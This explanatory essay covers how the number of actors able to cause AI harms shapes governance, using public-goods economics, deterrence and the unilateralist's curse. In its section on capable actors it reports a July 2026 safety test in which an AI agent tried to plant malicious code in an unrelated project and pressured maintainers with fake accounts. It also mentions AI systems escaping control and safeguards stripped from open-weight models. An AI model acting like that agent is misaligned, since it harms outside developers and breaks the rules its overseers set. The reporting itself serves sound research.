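# How the number of capable actors changes the governability of AI risks

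## What makes a risk governable, and who counts as a capable actor?

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company policies and technical controls that shape how people build and use AI. Part of it deals with severe harms, such as attacks on power grids, engineered diseases, or AI systems that escape their operators' control. How hard it is to prevent such a harm depends a good deal on how many parties could cause it. The economics of public goods, deterrence theory and the history of arms control all bear on this relationship.

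AI already does much of the work in some large cyberattacks. In *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (2026), Cimpanu reported that one attacker took more than 50,000 secrets, tokens and keys (credentials that programs use to log in to each other) from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank. In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Markovic reported that Google and its security firm Mandiant had found an attack framework that, without human input, exploited software flaws for which fixes already existed. Now suppose a worse attack of this kind puts most of a country's hospitals out of action for a week.

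If only three states could carry out a given attack, diplomats, intelligence services and armed forces would be responsible for preventing it. The three governments know one another, and each has hospitals that could be attacked in return. The threat of retaliation may be enough to deter them, provided that investigators can identify the attacker.

If thirty companies could cause a given harm, few of them would want to. The danger would come from theft, a careless test or a malicious employee. A government can list thirty companies, license them, inspect them and take them to court. It has less power over the ones abroad, and a single lax company could be enough to cause the harm.

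If three million people were able to disable a hospital's computers, nobody could list them all. If one in 100,000 of them wanted to, there would be thirty attackers, and governments would have no way to negotiate with them. Police would catch some of them afterwards. Hospitals would have to do most of the work of prevention by fixing software flaws quickly, keeping backups and rehearsing how to treat patients without computers.

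### Governable risks and public goods

A risk is governable when feasible institutions can hold it below a chosen level without taking more money or freedom than their members will accept. The chosen level varies with the harm. A society may tolerate thousands of stolen passwords a year but not one engineered pandemic in a century. A risk can become ungovernable even when control is technically possible. For example, a state that searched every computer might stop most attackers, but few democracies would agree to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar point about developers, arguing that as the cost of building advanced AI falls, government oversight of ever-smaller actors becomes both difficult and undesirable.

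Protection from the hospital attack is, in large part, a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives economists' usual definition. A good is public if it is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out of it. National defence is the standard example. Fish in the open ocean don't qualify, because a fish that one crew catches is gone for the rest. Neither does a satellite network, because its owner can lock people out.

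People tend to underpay for public goods. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, while the benefit goes to everyone, including rivals that spent nothing. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect companies and states to hold back for this reason and rely on what others spend. They also distinguish safety from the means of producing it. Safety may benefit everyone, but computing power and skilled staff are scarce, and some safety techniques also make a system more capable. A government that shares such a technique may be helping a military rival.

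The number of actors also matters. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which some member gains so much from a good that it will provide it whatever the others do. A great power could be in that position on AI safety, but one person among three million could not. Goods also differ in whether they depend on the total of all contributions, the best one or the worst one.

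### Who counts as capable

A capable actor is a state, company, group or person that can cause a specified harm using AI and resources it can spare. The harm must be specified because someone who can steal passwords with an AI agent may be far from able to shut down a power grid.

An actor needs money, skill and time to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well models attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one long attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, from the US company Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese. Almost anyone could afford that. But on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about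 step 11, even with no defenders fighting back. At that level, far fewer people could bring down a well-run hospital than could afford to try.

An actor can count as capable without intending harm, so the count should include careful institutions as well as criminals. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes a test that AISI ran in July 2026. An AI agent could not solve a challenge within the rules, so it tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainers into accepting it. The maintainers refused, and AISI reported no real-world harm. But during the test, a public body that exists to reduce AI risk could have damaged other people's software unintentionally.

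### Builders, holders and users

"The number of actors" can mean at least three different numbers.

Builders are actors who can train frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at a given time. *Leading AI companies*, by the research institute Epoch AI, refers to "a handful of companies and research labs". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, and adds that leading Chinese labs compete with fewer resources. The number of builders grows slowly because the price of entry keeps rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Mergers or bankruptcies could even reduce the number.

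Holders are those who have a copy of a dangerous model's weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work. A closed model may have few holders beyond the company, its hosting providers and any successful thief. Theft is a serious possibility because corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced states, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The number of holders rises abruptly when a developer publishes the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publication by two weeks to strengthen safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so fewer people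 can run it than can download it. But the number of holders does not come down again. AISI points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, pass copies on and run them where no one is watching.

Users reach a model through a service that its developer runs. Their number can grow as fast as the company signs up customers, but the company can also reduce it by banning accounts or withdrawing the model. It can also monitor requests and add filters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

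Who counts as capable of causing a harm depends on what kind of access to a model is enough to cause it. In February 2026, a hacker who wanted to use Claude Opus 4.6 had to become a customer, and Anthropic could close the account. By mid-June, that hacker could download GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed as similar. In four months, unsupervised access to that level of skill had spread from a few firms to anyone with suitable hardware, although the number of developers building such models had hardly changed.

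Early AI regulation focused mostly on developers. Kembery (2024) explains in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that this made sense because frontier training needs huge data centres, which are expensive, visible and few. Regulators could use the amount of computing in a training run as a rough sign of danger, as the EU's AI Act does. Kembery warned that smaller models, open weights and training across scattered machines would weaken that approach, because a dangerous system might then fall below the compute threshold.

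### Four means of control

Deterrence prevents an act by threatening consequences that outweigh the gain. It requires an adversary who can notice the threat, weigh it and change course, and a way to establish who carried out the act (attribution). *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) questions whether an AI system outside human control would meet these requirements, since sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps even force might not deter it.

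Agreement means that each party accepts limits on condition that the others do too, so each wants a way to check that the others comply. A developer who can see that its rivals are not racing ahead has less reason to rush. The introductory course AI Safety Fundamentals calls this effect "assurance".

Nonproliferation means keeping a capability from reaching new actors. In AI, it has mostly consisted of export controls on advanced chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* extends the idea to models that could automate AI research, and to the algorithms and data behind them.

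Resilience is a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm. Measures such as software repairs, backups and vaccines build resilience without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Building it can be slow. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University whom Lake interviewed, said in October 2026 that AI had made old software flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence had not sped up. Yang thought this imbalance might be temporary.

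Deterrence, treaties, nonproliferation and resilience require different amounts of knowledge about the actors. A government cannot threaten people it cannot identify, or sign a treaty with them. It can practise nonproliferation without knowing every would-be attacker, as long as it can guard a chokepoint, an input or supplier that every route to the capability depends on. A hospital can improve its backups without knowing anything about who might attack.

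### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether a chokepoint lasts depends on what a policy is trying to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of performance drops quickly once someone has reached it. A policy with a frontier target covers whatever systems are newest and most expensive at the time, whereas one with a fixed-capability target covers a set level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid, which gets cheaper to reach each year.

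Kembery quotes a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to create would cost $100,000 five years later, which a small criminal group could afford.

Toner imagines a history of the atomic bomb in which the amount of uranium needed for a weapon keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control becomes both more intrusive and less effective. Similarly, Toner thinks export controls on chips could plausibly limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, but cannot stop someone from stacking eight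 in a basement.

Races between states or companies mostly involve frontier targets, because the racers want to be ahead and a system that everyone can copy gives nobody a lead. Loss of control of the newest systems is also mostly a frontier problem. Toner explicitly leaves it out of the case against nonproliferation, arguing that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in bad hands but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. Misuse by small groups is a fixed-capability problem. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital needs a model good enough for that attack, and the best model may add little.

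The division is not sharp. If a frontier system can escape its operators, an equally capable one may be cheap a few years later, and many careless operators could then lose control of one. The fixed level can also move, because a hospital that repairs its software raises the skill an attacker needs. Some people conclude from this that the frontier is what matters, since defenders with the newest models can protect against attackers with older ones. Toner accepts that this works to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one use of the time before a capability spreads, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

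### From a few actors to many

A dangerous new capability usually starts with a few developers, whom others can monitor and threaten. As costs fall and model weights circulate, it reaches people nobody can identify. This suggests the hypothesis that as a capability spreads, its risks change from a deterrence problem among a few actors to a weakest-link problem among many, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful or most hostile actor.

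*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any deterrence arrangement over frontier AI will be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. AI Safety Fundamentals stresses that one bad decision, perhaps by an actor with good intentions, may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that each newly capable developer is another party who could make such a decision.

Nuclear weapons are the awkward case for the hypothesis, because few states have them even though the knowledge behind them is decades old. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) attributes the difference to materials, since a bomb needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a published model is easy to copy. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes high barriers at the AI frontier and falling barriers to copying what already exists. If that is right, the hypothesis should hold for hacking tools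 sooner than for the training of frontier systems. It would fail for any capability that keeps a chokepoint after its first holders lose their lead. It would also be much weaker if nearly all newly capable actors neither wanted to do harm nor were likely to do it by accident, or if a few strong defenders could protect everyone else.

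## How do separate actors' efforts combine into safety for all?

Whether a few strong defenders can protect everyone else depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that they add up. If one factory removes three tonnes of soot from the air and another removes five, the town is rid of eight. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that many public goods work differently, and compared three aggregation rules, the formulas that turn individual contributions into the amount everyone gets. With x₁ to xₙ as the contributions of n actors and X as the shared result, the rules are:

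- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest contribution

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good is protection from the sea on a low-lying island, where each inhabitant builds the dike along their own stretch of coast. If three islanders build to two, five and nine metres, water pours in once the sea rises above two metres, and the extra height of the other dikes doesn't help. If they instead spent two, five and nine hours clearing a shared beach, the beach would get sixteen hours of work. If they built watchtowers of two, five and nine metres, a lookout on the tallest would see a storm first and could warn everybody.

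The economist Scott Barrett applied the scheme to states in the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and Anomaly's (2009) review of the book goes through the main examples. A missile system that could divert an asteroid is a "single best effort" because one rich country could build it and make everyone safer. Polio eradication is a weakest-link good because it fails if even one country lets the virus circulate. Slowing climate change is an "aggregate effort", Barrett's term for summation. The large emitters have to take part, but Monaco's emissions make no real difference.

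Barrett also has a category called mutual restraint, for goods that states supply by agreeing not to do something. AI Impacts (2016) gives nuclear nonproliferation as an example and considers it difficult because many countries have strong individual incentives not to restrain themselves.

### Weaker links and better shots

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that most cross-border problems fall between the extremes. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution counts most, the second smallest counts next, and so on. For example, a virus is most likely to enter a computer network through the worst-protected machine, but protecting the other machines still prevents some infections. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution counts most, but smaller ones still help. The world gained from having both Salk's and Sabin's polio vaccines, even though one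 was presumably better than the other.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in the original article, wrote the intermediate cases as a weighted sum, ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and multiplying each by a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest 0, it is the weakest link. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, dikes of two, five and nine metres would protect the island as well as a uniform dike of about 3.9 metres. Arce and Sandler suggest that an island's terrain could produce something like this, perhaps because water that comes over one stretch does not reach everybody.

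Richard Cornes examined the intermediate rules in a 1993 article, *Dyke maintenance and other stories*. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, covered the whole range with one formula, X = (x₁^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ). At ρ = 1, X is the sum of the contributions. X approaches the largest contribution as ρ grows and the smallest as ρ falls far below zero.

Which rule applies depends on how the good is defined. Arce and Sandler list promoting nuclear nonproliferation as a better-shot good, which makes sense if one powerful state can do most of the inspecting and persuading. AI Impacts classifies nonproliferation itself as mutual restraint, because every state without the bomb has to keep refraining from getting one.

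### How much effort each actor makes

An aggregation rule determines what a set of contributions produces, but not how much each actor will contribute. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian modeled that choice for the reliability of computer systems. Actor i makes an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit. An aggregation rule F combines everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. A working system is worth vᵢ to actor i, so the actor's expected payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Varian looked for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of efforts where no actor can do better by changing only their own effort.

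Suppose that the probability that a system works is P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk, and that everyone values a working system at 1. An actor working alone adds effort until the probability of failure falls to c, the cost of a unit of effort, because beyond that point more effort costs more than it gains. Suppose also that Company A, with a cost of 0.1, and Company B, with a cost of 0.4, depend on the same program. Working alone, Company A would stop at a reliability of 0.9 and Company B at 0.6.

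Under summation, A does all the work. A's 2.3 units of effort bring reliability to 0.9, which is more than B would choose on its own, so B contributes nothing. A also stops too early because it ignores the benefit to B, whereas the two would aim for 0.95 if they decided together. The company with higher costs can even end up doing all the work. If B valued the program at 5 instead of 1, B's ratio of value to cost would be 12.5 against A's 10, and B would do everything at four times A's cost per unit of effort.

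Now suppose that A and B look after separate parts of the program, and the program fails if either part does. Under this weakest-link rule, B stops at 0.6, and A stops there too because further effort would be wasted. The company with the lower ratio of value to cost sets the level for both. If they decided together, they would aim for 0.75, where the probability of failure equals their average cost. Any matched level below 0.6, including zero, is also an equilibrium, since neither company gains by being more careful than the other.

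For best-shot goods, Varian concludes that A again does everything. Cornes and Hartley, who used a somewhat different payoff, found that several equilibria can exist, each with a different sole provider. This is possible in Varian's model too. If B's cost changes to 0.2 and everyone expects B to do the job, B provides a reliability of 0.8. A could provide 0.9, but it would have to start from scratch and spend 0.23 to gain 0.1, so it stays idle even though its cost is lower than B's.

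Cornes and Hartley also show how a provider can gain by giving money away. Two actors each have an income of 8. One spends 4 on the good and the other free-rides, so the provider's payoff is 16 and the free rider's is 32. If the provider instead gives 4 of its income to the free rider, the free rider has enough income to want to spend 6 on the good. The original provider's payoff then rises to 24 and the other actor's to 36.

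### What happens as the number of actors grows

In Varian's model, adding identical actors does not make a weakest-link good less reliable. If every actor has a cost of 0.25, reliability reaches 0.75 with two actors, nine or a thousand, which is also the best they could achieve together. Under summation, voluntary effort also produces 0.75 for any number of actors, but a larger group ought to do more because more people benefit. The joint optimum rises from 0.88 for two actors to 0.97 for nine, so free riding gets worse as the group grows.

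When actors' costs of improving safety differ, the highest cost in the group sets reliability under the weakest-link rule, and the lowest sets it under summation. A larger group is more likely to include actors with unusually high and unusually low costs.

For example, let each actor's cost be a random number between 0 and 0.5. With n actors, the expected highest cost is 0.5 × n/(n + 1) and the expected lowest is 0.5/(n + 1). Expected reliability is 1 minus those figures:

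| Expected reliability | 2 actors | 9 actors | 99 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, each acting alone | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Weakest link, joint optimum | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Summation, each acting alone | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Summation, joint optimum | 0.92 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

The weakest-link figure levels off near 0.5 only because no actor in the example has a cost above 0.5. If costs ranged up to 1, expected reliability would be 0.33 with two actors, 0.10 with nine and 0.01 with 99. So the number of actors matters less than whether newcomers are worse than existing members. Going from thirty to sixty licensed companies with similar security teams could leave reliability about the same, but adding one company that finds security much more expensive could pull the whole group down to its level.

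Under the weakest-link rule, the gap between what actors do alone and what they could do together widens from 0.08 to 0.20 as the group grows from two to nine. Varian worked out which legal rules would close such gaps. For a summation good, a court should fine whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply, and the fine should equal everyone else's losses. A weakest-link good requires everybody to act, so courts need a negligence rule instead. They set a standard of due care, and anyone who falls short of it pays for the others' losses if the system fails. With costs of 0.1 and 0.4, a standard of 0.75 would make it worthwhile for Company B to go beyond 0.6. It also gives each company reason to expect the other to meet the standard.

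The outcome also depends on the order of moves. Varian finds that if one actor in a weakest-link group moves first and the other can see its effort, they reach the best of the available equilibria. When reliability depends on the sum of efforts, taking turns leaves reliability the same or lowers it, because the first mover may be able to leave all the work to the other.

### When weakest-link goods are easy to provide

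Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is much milder for weakest-link goods than for summation goods, and more severe for best-shot goods. Someone who shirks on a beach clean-up loses a little of the benefit and keeps all their free time, but an islander who builds a low dike leaves their own house exposed to flooding. Hirshleifer thought this explains why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty.

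If Hirshleifer's conclusion carried over to AI, safety would be easier to organise voluntarily wherever it depended on the least careful actor. But his conclusion assumes that actors trust one another enough to reach the best equilibrium, and that they all want the public good.

Trust is harder in a large group when everyone must contribute. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, discusses a textbook game in which two players each receive 2 if both contribute, and contributing costs 1. A player should contribute only if the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If the game has ten players who must all contribute, each needs to be about 93% sure that each of the other nine will. With a hundred players, the figure is over 99%.

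Cornes and Hartley reached a similar result by treating the weakest-link rule as the limit of their general formula as ρ falls towards minus infinity. The limit selects one of the many equilibria. It is not the best one, and it gets worse as the group grows, even if all the members are identical. This is because an actor in a group of n who alone adds a unit of effort raises the shared level by only about 1/n of a unit. In one version of their example, each actor has an income of 10, and in the best equilibrium everyone contributes 5 whatever the size of the group. In the selected equilibrium, each actor contributes 3.3 in a group of two and 1 in a group of nine. Cornes and Hartley add that laboratory experiments have not supported the idea that players settle on the best equilibrium.

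Weaker-link goods can also bring free riding back. In one of Arce and Sandler's games, two players can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. Both would earn 4 if each contributed 2 units. But in every equilibrium without randomizing, one player contributes 1 unit and earns 1, while the other contributes nothing and earns 3. Adding a third player makes better equilibria possible, in which two players contribute 2 units each and the third contributes 1. Cornes and Hartley found the opposite, so the effect of group size on weaker-link goods depends on the assumed payoffs.

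The assumption that everyone wants the good matters more for misuse of AI. An actor who gets no value from a safe system will make no effort, and under the weakest-link rule reliability is then zero for everyone, whatever the others spend. An attacker is worse still, because they gain from the failure. Anomaly criticises Barrett for a related mistake, treating things such as a ban on genetic enhancement as global public goods although many people may not want them. The framework appeals to Anomaly because it deals with outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views, but a criminal who makes money from paralysed hospitals does not benefit from keeping them safe.

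Varian models attackers separately, by subtracting their effort from the defender's. The side with the lower ratio of cost to gain prevails. If that is the defender, it makes just enough effort to deter the attacker, who gives up. If it is the attacker, the defender has to make its maximum effort.

Varian's condition is too favourable to defenders if reliability follows the curve used above. A defender with a ratio of 0.1 makes 2.3 units of effort and reaches a reliability of 0.9. According to the condition, any attacker with a ratio above 0.1 should give up. A small attack does achieve little against this defence, but an attacker who also makes 2.3 units of effort cancels it completely, and this is worthwhile for anyone with a ratio below about 0.39.

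Brooks points out that an islander who cannot rely on the neighbours can instead build a dike all the way around his or her own land. If two people share a square island equally, each has coast equal to two sides of the square. Either one can stop depending on the other by also building a wall across the middle, for a total of three sides. Cooperating would still take less wall, since one dike around the island is four sides long, while two separate dikes sharing the middle wall total five.

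Brooks argues that most textbook examples of weakest-link goods have a similar way around the weakest link. In the Second World War, convoys supposedly moved at the speed of their slowest ship, but they left ships with engine trouble behind, and the fast *Queen Mary* made most of the Atlantic crossing alone. A hospital's offline backups, like the inner dike, limit the damage if an attacker gets in through a careless supplier.

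### Which AI safety goods follow which rule?

Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety work by the same three rules. They put shared standards for safety assessments under aggregate effort, basic safety and monitoring capacity in every country under the weakest link, and breakthroughs such as formal verification (using mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified) under best shot. The boundaries are not firm, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with looser rules. To the extent that they do, shared standards are only as good as those of the laxest country.

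Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is closest to a better-shot good. Every developer can use a technique that one laboratory publishes, and other laboratories' work still helps by catching mistakes. Having more researchers also raises the chance that one succeeds. A country without the skills to do the work could pay a stronger laboratory to do it, much as in Cornes and Hartley's example of the gift.

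If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on how well the least careful builder uses the technique. Overall safety is then roughly X = min(best technique available, lowest standard of use). Once a good technique exists, doubling the research budget doesn't improve safety if one builder in five ignores the technique.

The security of model weights is a weakest-link good among the holders of any one closed model. A thief needs only one copy, so a developer's excellent security is of little use if a hosting provider keeps the same weights on a poorly guarded server. Hirshleifer's optimism has some basis here, because the holders are few, know one another and stand to lose money from a theft. That optimism does not extend to the models of different companies. After Z.ai published GLM-5.2, guarding Claude Opus 4.6 carefully did much less to keep its level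 of hacking skill scarce.

Shared restraint on dangerous training follows the weakest-link rule if one breach is enough to cause the harm. But an islander who builds a low dike only saves some labour, while a developer who breaks a pause can gain a lead over its rivals. Suppose an unbroken pause is worth 2 to each of two developers. If a lead over a paused rival is worth 1, each prefers to keep the pause as long as the other does. If the lead is worth 3, each prefers to break it. Blomquist and colleagues fear that rival states deciding how much to spend on safety are in the second situation. They call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although both would be better off if neither did.

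If the danger comes from the overall pace of progress rather than any single training run, restraint is closer to a summation good, whose benefit depends on the total of everyone's contributions. A pause by the few largest developers would then achieve most of the benefit, even if smaller ones carried on.

Outbreak detection can follow any of the three rules. Laboratories that watch the same city provide a best-shot good, since the first to spot a new pathogen can warn everybody. Across regions, which rule applies depends on how the outbreak begins. Suppose that nine regions would notice a new disease in five days and a tenth would need forty. A natural outbreak that is equally likely to start in any of them goes unnoticed for 8.5 days on average, and an improvement in any region lowers that average, as under summation. But someone who releases an engineered virus on purpose can choose the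 tenth region, where detection takes forty days. Blomquist and colleagues treat disease control as a weakest-link problem because a disease that arises in one place can cross borders. That description fits a deliberate release better than a natural outbreak. The same distinction applies to software, because attackers look for badly run systems, while accidental faults strike well-run and badly run systems alike.

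Blomquist and colleagues themselves set out several objections to framing AI safety as a global public good. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the leading developers and states may find it easier to avoid theirs. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development. The same concern arose in climate negotiations, where it led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Companies may also do less safety research if others expect them to give the results away, and some may engage in "safety-washing", which means presenting capabilities research as safety research.

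The objection about responsibility is strongest for best-shot goods, because only a few actors can supply them and a general appeal to the world lets those few avoid responsibility. It is weaker for weakest-link goods, where leaving out a minor participant may defeat the purpose. Blomquist and colleagues likewise recommend fitting the response to the problem. They consider it a waste of time to negotiate an international agreement on something a single organisation can do, or to focus on individual firms when the work requires international coordination.

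## Does each additional actor add to the danger?

When a single failure can cause the harm, the simplest estimate of the danger combines every actor's chance of failing. Suppose that each of n capable actors has a probability p of causing the harm in a given year, and that no actor's conduct affects another's. One actor avoids the harm with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one causes it is therefore:

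P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, five actors produce a yearly risk of 0.5%, and 1,000 actors produce a risk of 63%. Keeping the total for 1,000 actors to 1% would require each actor's risk to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower. Risk also accumulates over time. At 0.1% per actor per year, five actors have a 39% chance of causing at least one disaster in a century.

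Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of causing harm. While the chance that at least one of them does so is small, it is close to n times p, so each new actor adds about as much danger as the one before. But this assumes that the actors are independent and that the thousandth is as likely to cause harm as the first.

### Unequal actors, shared mistakes and late arrivals

Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 actors are careful, with a yearly risk of 0.001% each, and ten are hostile, with a risk of 10% each. The average risk per actor is still about 0.1%, and the total is 65%, close to the earlier figure. The ten hostile actors alone would produce almost all of that risk, while the 990 careful ones alone would produce only about 1%. Making the careful actors perfectly safe would lower the total by less than half a percentage point, but stopping five of the hostile ones would lower it to 42%.

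As in Varian's weakest-link model, the number of actors matters mainly because a larger group is likely to contain worse members. If one newcomer in 100 is hostile, 1,000 newcomers include ten hostile actors. If a company could screen its customers so well that only careful people got through, doubling their number would add very little danger.

Actors also make the same mistakes. If all 1,000 actors rely on one safety technique that has a 0.1% chance of a hidden flaw, they fail together or not at all, and the chance of a failure stays at 0.1% however many there are. This is better than independent failures when one failure would be a catastrophe, but worse when damage adds up, as with attacks on hospitals, because everybody's defences fail in the same year.

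Not knowing p has a similar effect. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%. The average is 0.1%, but the total risk from 1,000 actors is 43%, compared with 63% if p were known to be 0.1%, because there is a 50% chance that the actors pose no danger.

The order in which actors arrive matters too. If each newcomer is half as dangerous as the one before, starting from 0.1%, the total never passes 0.2%. This might happen if defences improved quickly while the capability spread. AI Safety Fundamentals describes a reason to expect the opposite for a time. Some organisation may learn to build powerful AI well before any organisation learns to do so safely, and it expects the danger to be highest during that delay. Once a safe method exists, careless developers have less reason to use an unsafe one. A safe method doesn't help against people who want to cause harm, and they are more likely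 to arrive late, since the first holders are mostly large companies and states with a lot to lose.

### The unilateralist's curse

The danger can grow with the number of actors even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes actors who want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether a project would do more good than harm. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

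In this model, the project has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus an independent random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Suppose V is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 16% with one actor, 29% with two, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

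The group is biased towards going ahead even though none of these actors is, because the actor with the highest estimate decides the outcome. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse. As Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

The effect of adding actors depends on how bad the project is relative to the size of people's errors in judging it. If V is −3, a single actor wrongly judges the project worthwhile only 0.13% of the time, and the chance that at least one of twenty goes ahead is about 3%. With 1,000 actors, it is 74%. A small group is therefore fairly safe from terrible projects but not from debatable ones, while a large group is at risk from both. The same reasoning applies to releasing the weights of a powerful AI model, because one developer can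 do it alone and nobody can undo it. Developers may also gain customers and prestige from a release, so they may go ahead even if they haven't misjudged its value.

Bostrom and colleagues give historical cases. In 1859 an Australian grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it.

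Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias.

Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This won't work if they don't know who the others are, or if sharing the evidence is itself the dangerous act.

An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it worse. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this correction for a case where good and bad projects are equally likely. An actor should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above 0.54 when one other actor could do the same, and above 1 when three others could. To make the correction, an actor needs to know roughly how many others there are.

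Finally, actors can let a law, a vote or one chosen member decide. If V is −1 and five actors agree to follow the majority, the chance that the harmful project goes ahead falls from 58% to 3%. Requiring everyone's consent would instead let any one actor block a beneficial project. If V is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five does so. Bostrom and colleagues point to vetoes in the UN Security Council as a possible example.

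Leaving the decision to national law only moves the problem to states, since the country most favourable to the project will allow it. It is also unclear who should vote. Some people who could have gained the capability may have chosen not to because they thought it was dangerous. A vote among capable actors excludes them, so it is biased towards going ahead. A vote among companies that build frontier AI would have the same bias.

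Collective restraint has worked at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar Conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

The main objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies may have been too deferential, so the curse partly corrected another bias. Because the past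 successes came from a world that survived its mistakes, the historical argument is also weaker for projects that could kill millions of people.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that Szilard had also discovered an easy way to set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would leave dismissed students wondering what the danger was, and some would work it out. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and search people's homes. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and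 only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that they turned out to be hard to make.

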